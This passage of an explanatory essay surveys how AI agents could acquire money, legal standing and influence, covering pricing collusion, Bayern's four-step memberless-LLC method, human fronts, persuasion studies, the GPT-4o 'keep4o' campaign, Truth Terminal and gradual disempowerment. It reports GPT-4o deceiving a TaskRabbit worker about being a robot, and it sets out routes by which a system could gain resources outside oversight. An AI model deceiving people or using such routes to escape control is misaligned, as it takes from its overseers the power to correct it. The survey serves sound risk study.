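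Agents built on language models usually react more slowly than high-frequency traders, but thousands of them may run on the same few models. Anthropic warned after the first phase of Project Vend that such agents could go wrong for similar reasons at the same time. If all of them misread one piece of news as a reason to sell, there may be few buyers left. A pause in trading helps less in this case, because the agents may still be making the same mistake when it ends.

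### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Programs can also harm customers in a market that looks calm. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello had simple learning programs set prices for competing products in a simulation. Each program received only the last round's prices and could not send messages. It kept a table of the estimated profit from each possible price, sometimes tried a price at random, and updated the table with the result.

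The economists measured collusion by how far profits rose above the competitive level:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 if the sellers compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a single company that controls all of the products. With two sellers, the programs reached an average Δ of about 0.85. If each seller would earn $100 a week under full competition and $200 if they acted as one company, a Δ of 0.85 means each earns $185 a week. The average Δ fell to about 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

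High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. To check, the economists forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which makes it unprofitable, although nobody had programmed them to.

The programs learned slowly, typically needing hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change a minute, 500,000 rounds would take almost a year, and critics pointed out that costs, customers and competitors would all have changed by then. But a language model already has knowledge from its training. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave GPT-4 agents a similar pricing task and found that they settled on high prices within a few hundred rounds. Small differences in wording affected those prices, which stayed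 higher if the agents' instructions stressed long-term profit than if they also mentioned that lower prices bring in more sales.

Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that profit margins rose after stations appeared to adopt pricing software, but only where they had competitors. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only once all of them had adopted it. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software, so the evidence is only suggestive.

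The Vending-Bench agents made explicit agreements by email but kept breaking them. Such agreements would be illegal between real companies, and the emails would leave a written record. The learning programs colluded without making any agreement. US and EU competition law generally forbids agreements to fix prices but not high prices that each seller arrives at separately, so an authority might find that customers are paying too much but have nobody to prosecute.

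### Could an agent quietly grow rich?

Anthropic wrote after the first phase of Project Vend that more intelligent and autonomous systems "may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight". Compound growth makes this look easy. An agent that started with $1,000 and gained 1 percent every day would have about $38,000 after one year, $1.4 million after two and $54 million after three. It could work day and night, and for most of those three years its wealth would be too small to attract attention.

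Competition makes such returns hard to sustain. A trader's earnings depend on how much better it is than other traders, who can rent the best commercial models. A rogue agent running on openly released weights would be some months behind those models. Shops face the same pressure, since anyone can set up a similar agent and charge a little less. Collusion can keep margins higher, as the pricing experiments show, but higher margins also give newcomers more reason to undercut the group.

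Even an agent with a real advantage would run into the size of the market, because a large purchase pushes the price up before it is complete. A common rule of thumb estimates the effect as follows:

price impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order size / daily trading volume)

Suppose $100 million of a company's shares trade each day, their price typically moves by 2 percent a day, and an agent correctly works out that they are 0.5 percent too cheap. For simplicity, assume the agent pays the full price impact on its whole order.

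| Size of the order | Price impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 0.10% | $1,000 |
| $1 million | 0.20% | $3,000 |
| $2.8 million | 0.33% | about $4,600 |
| $4 million | 0.40% | $4,000 |
| $6.25 million | 0.50% | nothing |
| $9 million | 0.60% | −$9,000 |

The agent does best with an order of about $2.8 million and gains nothing from having more money. To earn more, it has to find mistakes in other markets. If it could find 1,000 equally good opportunities every trading day, it would make more than $1 billion a year, but it would have to find them before its competitors did.

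A limit on the size of each trade doesn't rule out great wealth. The Medallion fund, run by the US company Renaissance Technologies, is probably the most successful automated trading fund in history. It illustrates the limit, because for years it has paid out its profits instead of growing much beyond about $10 billion. Yet it has reportedly made more than $100 billion from trading since 1988. To do so, Medallion needed decades, a large staff of scientists and a company with a legal right to trade.

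Large positions are also hard to hide. In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed company's shares has to disclose it, brokers and exchanges report large futures positions to a regulator, and banks report suspicious transfers. These rules are better at exposing large holdings than small or dishonest gains. Sarao made about $40 million by trading, much of it honestly, and the authorities didn't charge him until five years after the flash crash. An agent that made a few million dollars could plausibly go unnoticed for as long.

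The argument that an agent could not get rich unnoticed is weakest for one that is far ahead of everybody else, because it could sell inventions rather than compete over existing products. A new medicine or a better battery can earn billions without moving a share price, but the agent would need laboratories, factories and customers, and everyone involved would know that somebody was selling it. An agent can also make money quickly by attracting attention. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media following, became a millionaire on paper in 2024 when people bought a token it promoted, but its gains depended on being noticed.

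An agent with a willing owner has much less to overcome, because a company can openly give it capital, register the business, and report its profits. The money then legally belongs to the company, even if the agent makes every decision about how to use it.

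## Owning property, running companies and hiring people

An agent with no company behind it can collect money in cryptocurrency, but using that money is harder. Suppose a rogue agent has saved $50,000 and wants to rent a workshop. The landlord needs a tenant who can sign a lease and whom a court can order to pay if the rent stops. If the landlord kept the deposit, the agent couldn't sue to get it back. The agent would also have to pass identity checks to open a bank account.

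All of these arrangements need a legal person, meaning anyone or anything that the law treats as able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans and companies are legal persons, but software isn't. LoPucki (2018) points out in *Algorithmic Entities* that the law regards even an intelligent program as property, which can't own anything or hold people to an agreement. Xu would replace the courts with smart contracts, programs that hold a payment and release it once the seller meets a condition. That works if a program can check the condition, such as whether the answer to a calculation is correct, but it wouldn't help much with a problem like a leaking workshop roof.

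### A company with nobody in it

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that US law already lets software borrow the legal personhood of a company. He first suggested this in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a common American form of business. Its owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules themselves in an operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

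1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software's hardware, and any rights in the program, to the company.
4. The founder resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The software is still not a legal person, but the company is, so the software can use the company to buy things such as a van, and nobody inside the company can overrule it. People outside can still sue the company, and the state can regulate or dissolve it. The software could be simple, such as a program that brokers cloud storage, but it would need some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default.

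Bayern suggests two alternatives in case a court requires every company to have members. The founder could set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Or the company could have human members with no real power. For example, it could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to join, and require 990 of them to approve any change. If 20 have agreed in advance to vote no, at most 980 can vote in favour, which is too few to pass anything.

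### Why such companies might be hard to suppress

LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, doubts that a company can stay memberless, but he agrees that the paired version would work and is alarmed by it. He calls a company that software controls without human participation an algorithmic entity. He expects such entities to do best in crime, because they cannot be arrested or deterred by prison. The software could also trade under the company's name, so customers might never learn that no human was in charge.

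LoPucki registered a corporation in Delaware, the most popular state for large US companies, to check whether the state requires a human manager. Under the corporation's founding document, an LLC would manage it in place of a board of directors. The state accepted the filing, but a human, LoPucki himself, was still behind the companies.

He gives several reasons why governments would struggle to suppress algorithmic entities. A company can register in one place and do business almost anywhere, and the law of the place where it registered still governs its internal affairs. If one state banned algorithmic entities, they could move to another. Governments also compete for registration fees, which made up more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s, so they have a reason to ask few questions. Many don't know who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell which have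 no human controller.

When LoPucki wrote, a bill to make US companies identify the people who control them had been before Congress for nine years. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. His point about detection has therefore held up. His conclusion that regulation is "virtually impossible" is less convincing, because a company registered in a lax jurisdiction still needs banks, landlords and suppliers in stricter ones, whose governments can set conditions for dealing with it.

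### What courts and registries could do

The lawyer Matthew Scherer thinks courts would refuse to recognise a company without members. Bayern replies that Scherer relies largely on definitions. For example, New York's statute describes an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so by this argument a company with no members would no longer be an LLC.

Bayern answers that a definition doesn't override the detailed rules that follow it, and that Virginia's statute explicitly covers companies that start without members. Under a model statute that several states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads the statute as letting the operating agreement change that period. Even a dissolved company can still sue and sell its assets while it settles its affairs, which can take years.

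He also asks how a case would reach a court. A robot's company might buy a house for $350,000, and the neighbours might discover the arrangement eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It isn't clear what wrong the neighbours would have suffered, or who should get the house if the court dissolved the company.

Bayern's argument about the wording seems stronger than Scherer's, but he chose a harmless example. A judge whose case involved thousands of defrauded customers would have a much stronger reason to adopt Scherer's reading. Bayern also accepts that legislatures could repeal the provisions he relies on.

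Registries have some checks. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said AI probably couldn't start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the process, as Government Technology reported. Delaware law also requires registered agents, who receive legal papers for companies, to follow rules on verifying their contacts' identities. Such checks may stop software that tries to register a company alone, but they would do little to stop Bayern's founder, who is a person with a real passport and can resign the next day.

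### Laws that deny AI personhood

Four US states have passed laws against AI personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Legislators have introduced similar bills in 12 states altogether, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). The bills have met little resistance. Tennessee's passed the state's House 93 to 2 (AI Law Wiki, 2026), and Oklahoma's passed its House 94 to 2.

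AI was a minor concern in the earliest of these laws. The sponsor of Idaho's law mainly wanted to stop animals and natural features from gaining rights, though the law also covered AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) describes a Washington state bill that would deny legal status to both AI and the weather. The bill followed a local vote to give a river legal rights.

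Later sponsors have had AI itself in mind. Ohio's sponsor argues from the religious doctrine that only humans are made in God's image. Oklahoma's sponsor told a reporter that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. He also wants to prevent companies from blaming accidents on their AI. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a Kentucky legislator's proposal with a similar aim, which would stop anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability. Preventing companies from shifting blame is the strongest of these reasons, because victims would get no compensation if a company could transfer blame to a program with no money.

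The laws change little for now, since AI systems already had no legal rights. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood in future. According to AI Frontiers, they don't address whether something that isn't a person can run a company, so Bayern's method remains available. Missouri's bill would also bar AI from corporate roles and from owning property, according to Fox News. Even that bill might not cover a company set up his way, because the software owns nothing and need not hold any office.

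### Proposals to give AI limited rights

Delaware is considering the opposite approach. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that a state committee proposed a new kind of business in June 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a company whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. The company could own property, take on debts and go to court. Unlike Bayern's company, it would have one member, a person or another company, who must keep it adequately funded. It would also have to log its activities and tell everyone it deals with that it is a test. A committee would decide which companies to admit, officials could suspend them, and the programme would end after 30 months.

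Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that agents will trade whether or not the law allows it, so it is safer to give them a legal form that courts can reach. The member would normally not be liable for the company's debts. In a summary reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank warns that an owner could use this protection to limit what injured people can recover, because AI entities cost almost nothing to create and one business can be split into many with little money in each. For example, a company with $1 million can pay an injured customer $800,000. If the owner divides it into 20 companies with $50,000 each, the customer can recover only $50,000 from the one responsible. Zucca adds that many such companies may run on the same model, so a single defect could make them all cause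 harm at once. Delaware's committee could refuse obvious splitting during the trial, but splitting would be harder to prevent if anyone could form an AIC.

The proposal is still a draft. In October the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee requested documents about it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) notes that the proposal would exempt many of the companies' records from the state's freedom of information law, making it harder for outsiders to judge the experiment.

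The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts themselves. They argued in 2024 that if people may shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from theirs, it has a reason to resist first, and people who expect resistance have a reason to act sooner. If the two sides could trade under enforceable contracts, each would have something to lose by attacking. Courts could also fine a system that broke the law. As AI Frontiers observes, this wouldn't require the system to be conscious, only to have goals that need money or computing power.

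It may be hard to decide whom to fine when an AI system has thousands of copies. Arbel and co-authors (2026) propose a company that humans own and AI systems run, which they call an A-corp. They expect these systems to share control only with others that have the same goals, so the company would respond to penalties much as a single agent would. This assumes that AI systems can tell which others share their goals.

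The larger objection is that the same rights would help a rogue agent grow rich. Its wealth would give it a reason to obey the law only while courts could take that wealth away and it gained more from trade than it could by force. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that almost any rights for AI would gradually disempower humans, and they want a human in control of every system. Salib and Goldstein's argument is strongest for systems roughly as powerful as the people they deal with, and much weaker for a system that no court could punish.

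### Human fronts

An AI system could more simply gain legal standing through a human front, who signs the lease, opens the bank account or becomes a company director, and then follows the system's instructions. The front is already a legal person, so laws against AI personhood don't prevent this. LoPucki describes an established trade in nominee directors, some of whom agree to do whatever they are told. The law requires directors to act in the company's interest, but he finds that whoever appoints them often controls them in practice.

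A person paid to act as a front may know very little about who is paying them. In 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean computer workers pass as Americans. They got jobs at more than 300 US companies, and the scheme brought in over $17 million. The workers were human, but most of the companies didn't know who was really doing the work. An AI agent that relied on such a front would have less protection than a human employer, because the money in the front's account would legally belong to the front, and the agent couldn't go to court if the front kept it.

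An AI system could trick a person into acting as its front by offering what looks like an ordinary job. Criminals already use fake job advertisements to recruit people who pass stolen money through their own bank accounts, and an agent that writes convincing emails could recruit people the same way. The deception may fail when the employee wants to meet the boss or the bank asks where the money came from.

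A willing front knows that the employer is an AI system and wants to help it. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who invited a lawyer to his house for LaMDA, did not need to be paid or deceived. Such a person might be the most useful kind of front, since they would be less likely to steal the money and might cover for the system. But their loyalty depends on a belief that may not last. The man who tried to free ChatGPT later decided he had been deluded. The police can also find and question all three kinds of front, so a system that relies on one of them can lose its home and its bank account in one day.

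### When AI systems hire people

The best-known case of an AI system engaging a worker came from a test of GPT-4, which OpenAI let a team at the Alignment Research Center (later METR) carry out before the model's release in March 2023. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had instructed the model to reason aloud, and it wrote that it should not reveal what it was. It then replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

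The testers helped GPT-4 a great deal. It couldn't use a browser, so a researcher carried out its commands on web pages and described the results. The testers had also pointed it towards TaskRabbit, though the model came up with the excuse itself. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 could deceive someone in a short exchange, but not that it could have found and hired a worker alone. Agents now depend less on people to get past the kind of check GPT-4 faced. In the British government test, one agent got past several without hiring anyone.

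Agents still need people for physical work. In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman, a site where people advertise their skills and hourly rates to AI agents. Tens of thousands signed up within days, but a Wired reporter who joined found few jobs, and most of those were publicity for AI start-ups. The sign-ups suggest that an agent with money could easily find willing workers without hiding that it was an AI. The site is weaker evidence that agents can organise useful work, because people had set up the agents and often seemed to want publicity.

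Checking the work may be harder than finding someone to do it. Bayern imagined software that runs a chain of vending machines, pays people to fill them and checks that they did. A photograph might show that a machine is full, but not that a worker was polite to a customer. Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market in San Francisco, had trouble recognising even ordinary objects in its own shop.

Luna hires the shop's employees and has dismissed one of them, so it has more authority over people than GPT-4 had over the TaskRabbit worker. But Luna can't legally employ anyone, and the contracts and the lease depend on the humans and the company behind the shop. The staff also do the physical work and correct some of Luna's mistakes. If they all resigned, Luna could advertise for replacements, but a person would have to let them into the shop.

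## Winning influence over people

An AI agent can hire people only while it has money and somebody to sign the contracts. But people also do a great deal without pay, because they believe in something, are fond of somebody or enjoy being part of a group. An AI system could gain influence in similar ways, by changing people's beliefs, winning their attachment or gathering followers who act for it. Researchers have measured persuasion far more carefully than attachment or the gathering of followers.

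### Changing what people believe

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiments, which collected almost 77,000 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statement again. The models had instructions to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

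In the average version of the test, people who had talked to a persuading model ended up 9.4 points closer to its position than the control group. This figure measures how far opinions shifted, not how many people changed sides. Someone who moves from 30 to 39 still disagrees, only less firmly. The conversations took about nine minutes. When the researchers followed up a month later with participants who had talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

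Models were most persuasive when they presented facts, or claims that looked like facts. Those told to use evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average. Training mattered more than model size. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

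The researchers also took a small open model and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, the same as one version of GPT-4o. A rogue agent running on modest hardware might therefore be nearly as persuasive as one with access to a leading model.

The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Across all the tests, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78 to 62 percent when its instructions emphasised information. Lying doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy more likely fell because a model producing dozens of claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones.

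Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to move. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The conversations raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the increase remained a month later. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points toward Harris, about four times the effect of television-style video ads in the previous two elections. Scientific American reported larger effects among about 3,600 participants in Canada and Poland, and the effects reached double digits for a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs. Models arguing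 for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although all the models were told to stick to the facts.

Later experiments compared AI with skilled humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes. They moved people's views 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved them another 4.6 points. The models won largely because they wrote more. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

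The same project tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had chatted with an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had chatted with professional fundraisers.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a measurable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. A single conversation can still have a small effect months later, but an AI system would have to keep talking to people to keep them convinced.

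### From paid conversations to daily life

The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk, and the researchers paid them. Those in the election study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In daily life, most people don't discuss tax policy with a chatbot, and anyone who does can stop when they get bored.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured the effect of covert persuasion by a general-purpose chatbot they had built. First, 3,160 Americans used the chatbot for four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of this second group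 had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If participants had voted on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by 1 point, too small to distinguish from no effect.

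The main obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the participants in the hidden-persuasion group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot. Even then, 40 percent never encountered it. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it typically devoted 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who received more of these short messages weren't noticeably more persuaded, but they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

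A company that cared less about being caught could push harder than Velez and colleagues did, by raising the subject more often or training the model to persuade. But the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably created more openings than ordinary use would. They also cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

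A rough calculation shows how quickly a large effect shrinks:

average shift = share of people reached × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign persuades 5 percent of voters to have a full conversation, each of their opinions shifts by 9.4 points, and 40 percent of the effect remains a month later. Average opinion among all voters will then have shifted by about 0.2 points. The 5 percent is invented, but the other two numbers come from the experiments. This shift could decide a very close election but would go unnoticed in most others.

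Distrust is a less reliable protection. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less successful at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. But disclosing that a chatbot is selling something may not protect people much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 61 percent of shoppers chose a sponsored product when a chatbot actively promoted it, compared with 27 percent when it only listed the sponsored items first. When the researchers labelled the products "Sponsored" and warned people in advance, 55.5 percent still chose one, and the drop from 61 percent could have been due to chance. People may be warier of a persuader they consider an opponent than of one they know has been paid.

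Rival messages should help more. In most of the experiments only one side spoke, but in a real campaign the other side answers, and it can rent an equally persuasive model. If both sides use such models, much of the effect should cancel out. Rival messages don't protect an employee who talks to a chatbot alone and tells no one.

Limited attention is therefore a good argument against the idea that AI will soon persuade whole populations. The argument is much weaker when a system needs to convince only one or two well-placed people, as in the AI-box experiments or when an agent used invented identities to try to deceive two software maintainers.

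### Attachment and the campaign for GPT-4o

People who enjoy a chatbot's company already give it attention a political campaign would struggle to get. According to AISI, more than a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction by the end of 2025.

The clearest case of attachment affecting a company's decisions involves GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Many users loved its warm and often flattering style, which came partly from training on users' ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew one update within days because the updated model agreed with people too readily. Training on ratings can make a model very likeable even if the model has no plan to be liked.

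On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with almost no warning. Users protested on social media under the slogan "keep4o". In the online communities that Lopez (2025) describes in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, many people grieved as if a friend or lover had died. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers and promised to give notice before removing it again. Some customers also complained for practical reasons, because they had built their work around GPT-4o or found GPT-5's answers worse.

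In January 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day, though with over 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, that could mean several hundred thousand. Users organised petitions and more protests, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It said that their feedback had influenced the personality of its newer models, which users could set to be warmer. OpenAI also had other reasons to remove GPT-4o, including lawsuits that blamed the model for suicides and mental breakdowns.

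The users' campaign therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. There is no good evidence that the model planned any of it. But an operator that can switch a system off at any time may still hesitate if doing so would upset many paying customers. Lopez worries that future models will learn from the episode that the tactic works, since accounts of it are now in the text that developers train on. That is possible, though the same text also includes accounts of the second campaign's failure.

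### Users who spread a persona

Being liked is more useful to an AI system if people also act on their feelings. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A system looking for helpers might therefore do better to find sympathetic people than to convert sceptics, although signing a petition takes little effort and people may respond differently to bigger requests.

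Something like this may have happened by itself in 2025. Lopez looked through hundreds of online accounts, mostly on Reddit, belonging to people who said they had "awakened" a being inside their chatbot. Almost all of these cases began with GPT-4o. Lopez calls the beings personas, meaning characters that a model plays in conversation, and finds that many kept returning to the same mystical ideas about spirals.

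The users then acted on behalf of these personas. They posted long manifestos that the chatbot had written, started forums and websites, argued for AI rights, and copied messages back and forth so that two personas could talk. Some shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in another person's chatbot. Others saved "spores", files describing a persona in enough detail to restart it later, sometimes on another company's model. A spore serves the same purpose as the small files that define an OpenClaw agent, except that a person copies it.

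Lopez considers most of these personas parasitic because they feed their users' false beliefs, but thinks the behaviour probably emerged without any human or AI intending it. Much of this remains uncertain. Lopez searched by hand and could find only people who posted publicly, so nobody knows how many others had a similar conversation and soon lost interest. Few complete transcripts were available, so it is hard to tell whether the chatbot or the user first suggested spreading the persona. Lopez also tried a few of the seeds on a newer ChatGPT model and found that about half worked, but judged this by whether the replies felt right.

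One reader objected that the word "parasite" hides a simpler explanation. People who believe that a sentient being is in trouble will naturally post on its behalf, the reader argued, and leaving out this belief is like describing Christianity without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that the chatbots had also encouraged users to feel important, and that a host's good intentions don't make a parasite harmless. The two explanations are compatible, since people helped because of this belief and kept believing partly because the chatbots agreed with almost everything they said.

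A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, argues that what spreads is an idea, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. Even a friendly and sincere persona could therefore be part of something harmful. The post predicts that, if the comparison with parasites is right, distinct variants should appear by late 2026, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid spread on social media.

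The little evidence available suggests a decline instead. In the comments on *Persona Parasitology*, the moderator of a Reddit forum estimated that such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. Someone who rechecked a set of cases found about half still active, and another commenter thought that new cases had largely stopped when GPT-4o disappeared. These are impressions rather than counts, but if they are right, the personas depended on one model that its owner could withdraw, which would not be possible with an open model that behaved similarly.

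### Truth Terminal

The chatbot Truth Terminal attracted followers who sent it money, and both it and some of its followers became rich on paper. People did much of what looked like the work of an independent AI.

| 2024 | What the AI systems did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talked to each other and made up a joke religion about an obscene internet picture | Andy Ayrey, an artist in New Zealand, set up the conversations and published them |
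| June | Truth Terminal, a new chatbot, wrote crude and funny posts about the religion and its own wish to be free | Ayrey trained it from an open model, opened an account on the social network X and chose which posts to publish |
| July | It told people that it wanted money and better hardware | Marc Andreessen, an American technology investor, sent it $50,000 in bitcoin |
| October | It praised GOAT, a new cryptocurrency token named after the religion | A stranger created the token and told the chatbot about it; speculators bought it |
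| November | It went on posting | Buyers pushed the token's total value above $1 billion; Ayrey looked after the chatbot's share |

Truth Terminal contributed the jokes, the requests for money and the endorsement. It couldn't have opened the account, kept the money safe or created the token the way these were done. Andreessen described his payment as an unconditional grant, and he knew he was giving it to a chatbot with a human behind it.

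The buyers of GOAT hoped to resell the token for more, so each had a reason to tell others about it, even without believing in the religion or liking the chatbot. At least while its price is rising, this makes a token an unusually effective way to gather followers, and much faster than persuading each person separately.

The valuation of more than $1 billion was also less reliable than it sounds, because it applied a price of just over a dollar to all of the roughly one billion tokens, though few changed hands at that price. Within months, GOAT had lost more than 90 percent of its value.

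Truth Terminal also benefited from being new. Crypto traders had rarely seen a chatbot with its own following and a gift from a famous investor. Its many imitators had to compete for the same people's attention, and an AI system that copied the method today could easily be ignored.

Ayrey could have ended the experiment in its first months by refusing to publish the next post. After October, strangers owned the token and could keep trading it whatever he or the chatbot did.

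## Spread through adoption, without an escape

People chose to give Truth Terminal money and to follow it. Companies and governments could similarly hand AI systems one task after another, on a much larger scale, until people have little say over the results. A system would not have to break out, copy itself or hide to spread this way, because somebody would approve each extension of its role.

### Why each step pays

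Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, and an employee checks every payment first. Each check takes $2 worth of the employee's time. The agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, and a mistake costs $500 on average. For every 1,000 payments, the checks cost $2,000 and prevent a loss of $500, so the company would save money by ending the checks.

But suppose one payment in a million also goes wrong in a way that costs $5 million. This adds an average of $5 to the cost of each unchecked payment, which makes the checks worthwhile. The company probably won't find this out in time. After 100,000 payments, there is still a 90 percent chance that it has never had such a failure, so dropping the checks will look like a good decision. These numbers are invented, but companies in general face this problem, because they see the savings from less supervision every month and the worst losses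 very rarely.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives several more reasons why companies would keep adopting AI. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose business to a faster competitor. AI systems can work all night, and a company that needs another one can copy the first instead of spending years training somebody. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that mostly don't apply to software. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, which makes the takeover more likely.

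### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues fear that these pressures will lead to gradual disempowerment, a slow and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. They argue that all three serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because all three depend on human work and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

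In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of national output for over a century. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did most of the work, workers would earn a smaller share of output, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want. Workers could still strike, but an employer that didn't need them could ignore the strike.

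Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has more reason to educate them and keep their goodwill than one funded by oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to weaken this incentive in a similar way to oil revenue. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, which has limited even dictators. Replacing them with automated forces might remove that limit.

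The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not decisive. Norway earns a great deal from oil, yet it was a stable democracy before it found any and has remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens to do most of its work, and a country with enough capable AI might not.

Culture has also depended on people, because an idea could spread only if people passed it on. An idea that ruined the communities that believed in it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading even after it has ruined the communities that believed in it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody character called Sydney, which became famous. Stories about Sydney then became training text for later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour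 in models from other companies.

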